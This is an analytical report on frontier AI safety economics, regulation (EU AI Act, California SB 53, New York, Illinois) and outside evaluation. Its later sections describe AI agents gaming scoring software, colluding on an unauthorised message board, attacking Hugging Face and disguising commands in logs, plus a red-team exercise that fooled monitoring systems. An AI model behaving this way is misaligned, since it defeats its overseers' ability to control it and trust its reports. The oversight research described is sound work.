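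The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. Each company then negotiates an access fee, adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The developer's data helps every company, but it suits each company's business less well than that company's own data.

Competition leads the companies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, but some of the extra sales come from its rivals, so the industry as a whole gains much less than the company does. Suppose there are five companies, their products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. Under Tsoy's formulas, each company's safety level is then 53% above the level that would maximise joint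 profit.

Adding competitors can still make each product less safe. If this example had two companies instead of five, each would aim for a safety level about 21% higher, because it would have a larger market share and more to gain from preventing accidents.

The developer may do too little safety training because it profits from safety only through its fees. Suppose bargaining gives it half of what its AI model is worth to each customer, and customers pay a flat subscription on top of running costs and do some safety training themselves. If the developer's data transfers moderately well to their businesses (ρ = 0.5 in the economic model), it does only about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise joint profit. Its customers would together be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate one by one, after the developer has decided how much to do.

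Tsoy finds that charging by usage can further reduce the developer's safety work, because it raises customers' cost per sale, so they sell less. Most of Anthropic's income comes from usage charges, which were about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

In this model, a government could raise safety spending by setting a minimum standard, fining companies for accidents or subsidising safety training. Minimum standards never reduce total safety investment here, though a very strict one could make the developer leave the market. Tsoy assumes the government enforces its rules perfectly.

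The main model has only one developer, so it leaves out the race between developers. It also covers only errors that become steadily rarer with more data, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk.

### Harm to buyers and harm to others

Buyers have little reason to punish a developer for harm to other people, and some want that harm. A customer looking for advice on making a weapon, for example, would prefer a developer with weaker safeguards.

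The law can make buyers pay for some of this harm. If a bank's AI agent breaks into another company's network and the victim can sue the bank, the bank has a financial reason to choose a safer agent. Without that liability, neither the bank nor the agent's seller pays for the damage.

Customers were in a strong position in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April, made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Their position was strong because they could see the fault, were its main victims and could easily try another chatbot.

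But customers had also helped cause the problem. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said users in small-scale tests had liked the update, while some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific launch test for flattery, and it released the update because users approved of it. It also believed that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. People may enjoy flattery in a single conversation and object only when they see the pattern.

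When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within about a day chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers. Customer pressure thus restored a model that, in OpenAI's own tests, scored nearly three times worse than GPT-5 on flattery, the fault users had complained about in April. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

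The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about restrictions that mainly protected third parties. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later demanded to be able to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons.

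The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

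The contract alone gave the Pentagon limited leverage because it was worth at most just over 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The designation was a larger threat because Anthropic could also lose business with military contractors. OpenAI's willingness to step in made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. Some consumers sided with Anthropic, and its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend. Competition therefore gave leverage both to the Pentagon and to customers who wanted the restrictions.

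### What large buyers could demand

Before it buys, a large customer can demand contract terms such as access to outside test results, prompt notice of incidents or the right to inspect safeguards. These terms would let the customer act on a weakness before it harms anyone, whereas reputation puts pressure on a developer only after buyers discover a failure.

Anthropic's largest customers seem big enough to make demands of the company. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, on 26 October. According to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), five customers provided about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. Many customers have no long-term contract and can reduce their spending at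 any time.

No single customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Demand is also growing fast enough to hide many departures. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that for every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. A developer short of computing power can also sell the capacity that a departing customer frees to someone else, which weakens the reputation argument because it assumes that lost sales are not replaced.

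### What insurers can price and inspect

If an insurer covers a developer's liability and a court orders the developer to compensate someone who isn't a customer, the insurer pays. Unlike most customers, the insurer therefore has a direct financial reason to look for dangers to outsiders that customers would never notice.

Suppose an accident would cost a developer $10 billion in damages, and its chance of happening each year is 2% with poor safeguards and 1% with good ones. An insurer that could tell how good the safeguards were would charge at least $200 million a year for full cover with poor safeguards and at least $100 million with good ones. The developer would then save about $100 million a year in premiums by adopting good safeguards. If the insurer couldn't tell the difference, it would charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer would save nothing by being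 careful. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how insurers try to limit moral hazard. They can make the customer pay part of each loss, monitor its behaviour, or require particular safety practices before covering it. They can also refuse a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

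The author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. He argues that insurance is most useful against catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, because the fear of losing sales does little to prevent such accidents.

A developer may neglect catastrophic risks partly because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is at most $1 billion. A safeguard that removed the danger for $2 billion a year would save society more than it cost, but the owners would lose money by paying for it.

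Insurance can narrow this gap only if it covers losses beyond what the company could pay itself. A $1 billion policy would cover 0.02% of a $5 trillion loss. The insurer might also go bankrupt, or owners might expect a government bailout. If the law doesn't make the developer liable, the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to inspect the developer.

Insurance against frontier AI catastrophes is also hard to price. Car insurers can learn from millions of past accidents, but these catastrophes have no comparable record, and a new model can change the risk before much evidence accumulates. Trout acknowledges that some insurers in other industries have charged too little to win market share. Some encouraged customers to go through a checklist or hide information to avoid liability, which would make an outside review of AI models less useful.

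Trout would prefer to require the few major developers to buy insurance covering only catastrophic risks from a single specialised insurer. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it covers. They would then share the cost of each other's accidents, giving each a financial reason to object to a rival's carelessness. The law would bar a developer from setting up its own insurer, since the risk would then stay inside the company. Trout doubts that such an arrangement would appear without government action.

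A single insurer would face no competitive pressure to lower its standards. But developers would have nowhere else to go if it made a mistake, and under mutual ownership it would be inspecting the developers that owned it. The proposal's success would depend heavily on whether the insurer could refuse to cover one of its most important members.

### What Anthropic's prospectus told investors

Investors can demand a higher return, sell their shares or vote against a company's managers. US securities law also lets them sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives a company a strong reason to disclose risks. These powers don't necessarily make investors favour caution, because a delayed release can also cost them money.

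Anthropic depends heavily on new models. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80% of its revenue in the quarter before the filing. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the share was the same that quarter, new models brought in at least $13.6 billion.

A six-month delay would not have eliminated all of that revenue, since many customers would have kept using older models. The figure is better evidence that customers move quickly to the newest model. They might also move quickly to a rival's better model, although switching between two Claude models is easier than changing supplier.

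Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi attributes this largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors', but notes that seasonal effects may have contributed. If so, falling behind competitors for even a few months can noticeably slow a developer's growth.

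Anthropic has also committed to large payments whether or not sales keep up. At the end of September, its agreements for computing power and other infrastructure came to about $895 billion, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can cancel some of these contracts, but many are binding. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company could run short of cash if growth slows, because its income varies with usage while its costs are mostly fixed.

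These commitments give Anthropic more reason to protect its reputation, because a scandal that drove customers away would be very expensive. But a cautious delay could also reduce sales while the company still had to pay its bills. Which effect is stronger depends on whether investors expect a particular danger to hurt the company, and much of the harm to others might not.

Anthropic was fairly open about this conflict in its prospectus. It said its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. It also said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may get them wrong. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard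 properly.

Investors learn about the danger from such warnings but gain no way to stop a release. Anthropic's seven founders, including Amodei, will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters after the listing, so other shareholders will not be able to outvote them on those matters, whether they want faster or slower releases. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide slowdown.

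Amazon and Google have more leverage over Anthropic than ordinary shareholders do, even though thezvi reports that their shares carry no votes. They supply it with computing power and handled 47% of its sales in 2025, according to Reuters. They could make better safeguards a condition of doing business. But they also develop competing models, so they might benefit from a demand that slowed Anthropic down, whether or not it improved safety.

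## What the law already requires to be reviewed

Customers seldom punish a developer for harming strangers, so much of the protection has to come from the law. The European Union and three American states now have laws on frontier models. These laws mostly require a developer to write down how it handles severe risks, publish part of that account and follow it. None requires a regulator to judge a model safe before its release, although the EU can restrict a model later. The British and US federal governments rely mainly on developers' consent.

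### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities could cause serious harm on a wide scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

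The Act doesn't specify the methods, but a code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, specifies many of them. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The report must explain why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. For its most capable models, the signatory generally updates the report at least every six months. The AI Office sees the report nearly in full, while the public may get only a summary.

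The code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Developers are exempt in some cases, such as when they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

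A developer can launch a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its report. Companies that build products on the model can complain if they think the developer has broken the rules, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a danger, but neither step suspends the launch.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it. If its tests raise a serious and well-founded concern, it can require stronger safeguards. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $40 billion in annual sales, 3% would be $1.2 billion, which could outweigh the sales gained by launching a few weeks early.

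### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. A well-funded start-up that trained an equally dangerous model before selling anything would still have to publish a basic release report and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework.

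A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from internal deployment. It must also describe how the company reviews its safety tests when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The text therefore seems to let a developer loosen its framework, release a model under the looser rules and publish the change afterwards.

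The framework has to address only catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The danger must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
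- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

A model that could defraud people of $500 million in a single incident would fall below the limit.

The release report is due "before, or concurrently with" making a new or substantially modified model available outside the company. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because the report can be published at the same time as the model, outsiders may have no time to object before release. In a staged release, the report is due when the first customers get access. Internal deployment and access for outside testers do not trigger the requirement.

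A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. This secrecy protects trade secrets and security, but it also keeps the summaries from giving rivals the early notice that pacing depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

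Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, although the office doesn't have to review their reports.

Nobody outside the company has a right to argue against a release before it happens. Employees who work on severe safety risks can take concerns to the state's attorney general, and SB 53 bars the developer from punishing them for it. They can sue over retaliation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, and a court can issue an injunction, but it would protect the employee, not stop the release. If the developer breaches its own duties under the law, the only penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general must seek in court.

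California enacted two further laws in September 2026 to improve the supply of competent auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An analysis for the California State Assembly described these organizations as, in effect, super-auditors that can assess whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. The law explicitly says developers don't have to hire one.

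A developer might still want such an audit because SB 813 makes it relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. The auditor can charge the developer market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each approved organisation will report annually to the state on its methods, governance and funding. Those reports don't have to include its findings about any particular model.

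The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and then bans unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), people will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final law mentions no waiting period.

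### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and mostly the same duties to publish frameworks and release reports.

New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will have somewhat more control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The regulator can also write rules that require more reporting. A developer can be fined up to $1 million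 for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state can sue over violations.

Under a provision that resembles a licence, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It contains no evidence about the model's safety, so it gives the office no basis for refusing a dangerous model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, compared with OpenAI's revenue of roughly $110 million a day.

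Unlike the otherwise similar laws in California and New York, Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires regular outside audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls.

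The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, shows in more detail how the audit might work. Under this version, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including passages the developer has removed from its public documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking notes or copies.

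The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied and explains any material departures from the rules. It also assesses whether senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

An annual audit lets an outsider formally disagree with a developer, but only after the developer has made the decisions under review. Customers move quickly to new models, so the audit may also cover models they have largely stopped using.

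### Voluntary review by national governments

A developer can let the US federal government's testing centre, CAISI, examine a model before release. The centre can tell the developer about a problem but can't require a test or a delay. The White House's 2026 executive order on frontier AI and its review framework have not made outside review compulsory.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, calls on companies to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Six companies signed, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The accord is not legally binding, so an auditor who found a serious weakness could not rely on it in court to stop a launch. It may influence companies mainly because breaking a public promise would embarrass them.

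The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, because no British law requires them to submit their models. It tests models for dangerous abilities, discusses the results with the developer, and publishes some of its findings. These tests measure danger more directly than a check of company paperwork does.

| Regime and status in late 2026 | Who it covers | Subject and timing of review | Who sees the result | Who can contest it | Power over a release |
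|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice; enforceable since August 2026 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Each model's risks at launch; for code signatories' top models, generally every six months afterwards | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Companies using the model can complain; scientific panel can raise an alert | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, usually after launch |
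| California SB 53; in force | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Framework yearly; report at each release; internal-use summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Public sees frameworks and release reports; state sees internal-use and incident reports | Employees can report concerns; attorney general can sue | None in SB 53 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; enacted, main systems due by 2028 and 2029 | AI auditors | Auditors' competence and independence; yearly reports from approved organisations | State; public register of auditors | Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct | None |
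| New York RAISE Act; begins January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Much as in California, plus a company disclosure statement every two years | Public and a new state office | Attorney general can sue | A developer must file and pay, but needs no safety approval |
| Illinois SB 315; duties begin in stages from 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Public gets a summary and redacted audit; state gets reports | Auditor can disagree afterwards; attorney general can sue | No safety approval before release |
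| US federal testing and White House Accord; voluntary | Companies that agree | Tests of individual models; audits of internal controls | Government testers or the company's auditor | Testers and auditors can advise | None |
| UK AI Security Institute; voluntary | Companies that agree | Tests of individual models, often before release | Institute and developer; some public findings | Institute can advise | None |

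### Following the rules and being safe enough

An auditor can find that a developer followed its safety framework even if the framework is too weak. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds in half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The model succeeds in 45%, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the tests properly and that the right executive approved the release. But these checks don't establish whether the model is safe, or whether the limit should have been 20%.

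The Illinois audit is mainly of this first kind. State law requires the framework to describe how a developer uses outside evaluators, but gives the developer considerable freedom over what it says. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" and Anthropic's promise to use them "as appropriate". An auditor would struggle to show that either company had broken its promise, even if no outsider had tested a particular model.

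Making these promises enforceable could discourage developers from making precise ones. In California, a developer that promises four weeks of outside testing but allows only three can be fined, while one that promises "appropriate" testing faces much less risk. New York's wording may help a little, since it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description of how they approach it.

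Checking compliance is still useful because companies don't always follow their own rules. For example, an auditor could have identified xAI's missing model card for Grok 4 without settling the difficult question of how much risk is acceptable. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting safety processes to showing that they work as intended. An audit of internal controls might find that staff routinely ignore a monitoring system's warnings, even though the written policy looks sound.

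To judge whether a model is safe enough, someone has to test it and decide how much danger is tolerable. The European Commission can do both under its new powers. California's verification organisations may eventually do the testing, but they will need standards that the state has yet to identify. SB 813 calls for working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The engineers would bring useful expertise, but they might prefer standards that their employers already meet.

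### Enforcement so far

The clearest enforcement step is California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites the July breach of Hugging Face. The breach shows how hard it can be to apply SB 53's incident rules. Of the law's four types of critical safety incident, two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach is not known to have caused anything on that scale.

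The remaining type is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing, and whether that qualifies would depend partly on whether they deceived the company and what the test was designed to provoke. Even if an event falls outside this definition, SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about it, and other laws continue to apply.

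California is not known to have fined anyone under SB 53. The public can't yet see how many incident reports the state has received, because its first annual summary of anonymized, aggregate figures isn't due until January 2027. New York's act has not taken effect, and the first audits in Illinois are more than a year away. The European Commission is not known to have fined a frontier developer or ordered a withdrawal, but it has had these powers only since August.

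The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters in September 2026. The investigation could lead to action against a company, but it is not a routine review of models, and developers don't need the agency's permission to release them. The federal testing centre, the White House Accord and the British institute have no penalties to enforce.

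### The argument over disclosure

California chose disclosure over stronger controls. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing covered models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts. Newsom asked for an approach based more closely on evidence about AI systems' capabilities, and an expert working group then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which took "trust but verify" as its guiding principle.

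*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, defends that approach. They argue that if policymakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for certainty, serious harm may come first. In their view, relying on developers' own practices and disclosures lets the state draw on developers' expertise now and learn how to write better rules later. One member of the writing group has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

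Disclosure can also change behaviour directly. Once a developer has published a framework, the state can punish the developer for breaking it, which was much harder when the commitments were voluntary. Employees can compare what the company tells the public with what they see at work. Customers and insurers can compare companies' practices, though only from documents that may omit sensitive details.

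Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. A developer might therefore violate its framework for months without anyone outside the company noticing. The Illinois audit addresses much of this objection. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

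Even perfect verification would not let a state block a release. If a report published on launch day revealed an unacceptable danger, SB 53 would not require the developer to delay the release while anyone reviewed the report. The attorney general could seek a fine if the developer had misled people or violated its own framework. But an honest developer that followed a weak framework could legally disclose the danger and release the model anyway.

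Defenders of disclosure can reply that the value of a power to block releases depends on the regulator's judgement. A regulator with little expertise might hold up a model that would help hospitals fix security flaws and miss a danger in another model. But a delay that applied to all developers would at least keep a careful one from falling behind its rivals, which disclosure does not do. Whether that benefit justifies the risk of bad decisions depends partly on how reversible the harm is. Disclosure works best when problems appear gradually and the state has time to respond, and it offers much less protection against a catastrophe that gives little warning.

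## How outside evaluators examine a developer

The disclosures that California and New York require are mostly a developer's own account of its safety work. Outside evaluators can check that account by testing the model through an external interface, or by working inside the company in an embedded assessment. They have mostly tested through interfaces. This lets them examine what a model can do, but they learn little about how the developer monitors and restrains it.

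### What an interface test misses

In an interface test, the developer supplies a version of the model and evaluators send it tasks over the internet. Evaluators sometimes get a copy that doesn't refuse harmful requests, which shows what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. They may also be able to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Charnock and colleagues note in their January 2026 paper on access that developers also share some technical information, but evaluators often can't verify it.

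A short access window limits how many times evaluators can repeat a test. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, evaluators with time for 50 attempts have a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed. With 200 attempts, that chance falls to about 2%. Too little time can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because evaluators can't rerun a test that gave a misleading result.

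More time with the finished model would still not reveal everything that happened during training. Charnock and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites research on OpenAI's o3 model, whose reasoning showed awareness of being tested 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% of the time later. A model might also learn to hide such reasoning before training ends. If a developer plans to use a model only internally, outsiders may never test it.

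Embedded evaluators can compare a written monitoring policy with the software running, then ask an engineer about any difference. A developer could try to copy its systems for remote testers, but the systems change so often that the copy might soon be out of date.

Some reviews fall between these two approaches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their internal use of AI. METR also reviews developers' written arguments. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Reviewing documents can expose a weak argument, but evaluators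 need access to the system itself to test whether a safeguard works.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In March 2026, METR's David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available to answer questions.

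Rein played a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. He found that some agent activity could escape monitoring, and that he could reliably fool the AI models that act as monitors. Anthropic fixed one gap within 24 hours of his finding it. Rein suspected that the system contained at least 5 to 20 basic flaws that agents with the right knowledge could exploit.

The agents were much worse at finding weaknesses. Rein asked them to sort 32 ideas for evading Anthropic's controls, half of them good and half bad. The best agent was right 59% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A human researcher scored about 90% on a sample of 12. METR (2026) adds in its June progress report that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could have read his notes.

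Rein concluded that Anthropic's monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by highly misaligned models within days or weeks, but would miss others. Much of his confidence depended on the models not knowing how the monitoring worked, so the safeguards could become less effective as models learn more about the company's systems. METR said none of his findings severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

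The assessment involved one evaluator and covered only part of the monitoring system. METR's published account doesn't mention any test of whether staff respond properly when a monitor raises an alert. Rein gave Anthropic a 26-page private report, and METR published detailed extracts in May. In October, METR reported that one of its employees had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They also found several new vulnerabilities.

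### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood first worked inside OpenAI after the July breach of Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent there in July and August. They had seven questions to answer, and OpenAI set the dates they could investigate. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

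The team studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for ways to trick the software that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

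In about 7% of the records, agents had disguised some of their commands so that the log didn't match what they had done. This is a problem for evaluators, who often depend on such logs.

The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They raised questions about the data in their first report, and OpenAI invited them back. In their second report they wrote that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set. They didn't learn until this third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. The name usually referred to the agent that had coordinated much of the cheating, so if the evaluators had stopped after two days, they might have misunderstood who was organising it.

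Even with the extra time, the evaluators could not run their own tests on the model involved or inspect OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. The records lacked about 10% of the agents' activity. The three evaluators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

### METR's review of Anthropic's pace

METR's next major review of Anthropic was about how fast the company was improving its models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed employees. It published the results on 5 November.

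The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

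The evidence on individual productivity was weaker. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the pace of progress, unless employees overestimated the benefit or much of the research depended on something other than their productivity. The model was also new, so some of its effect may not yet have appeared in the scores.

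The review relied partly on scores for unreleased models, so testing Anthropic's public models through their interface could not have produced all of its findings. Rivals also learned from the review that Anthropic was speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such notice can support pacing if it comes early enough.

However, Anthropic removed a lot of detail before publication. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said METR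 had been free to reach its own conclusions, and that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has since promised to host.

### Terms that give a review force

Developers and evaluators agree on the terms of these reviews privately. The recommendations from Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators more freedom than they had in the first two embedded assessments:

| Term | Anthropic in March and OpenAI in July and August | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
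|---|---|---|
| Access | Substantial access to part of Anthropic's monitoring; records, but no access to the model involved, at OpenAI | The same access as employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Questions | One part of Anthropic's safeguards; one incident at OpenAI, within limits that OpenAI set | At least agent monitoring, security controls and model alignment, with freedom to pursue unexpected findings |
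| Payment | No fee at OpenAI, but about $400,000 in free use of its models | No payment that depends on the findings and no significant commercial ties |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic scope and terms | Narrow limits on what a developer can remove; evaluators say whether the cuts affect their conclusions |
| Publication | Separate reports on one-off assessments | A detailed report at least every three months, and a published response from the developer |
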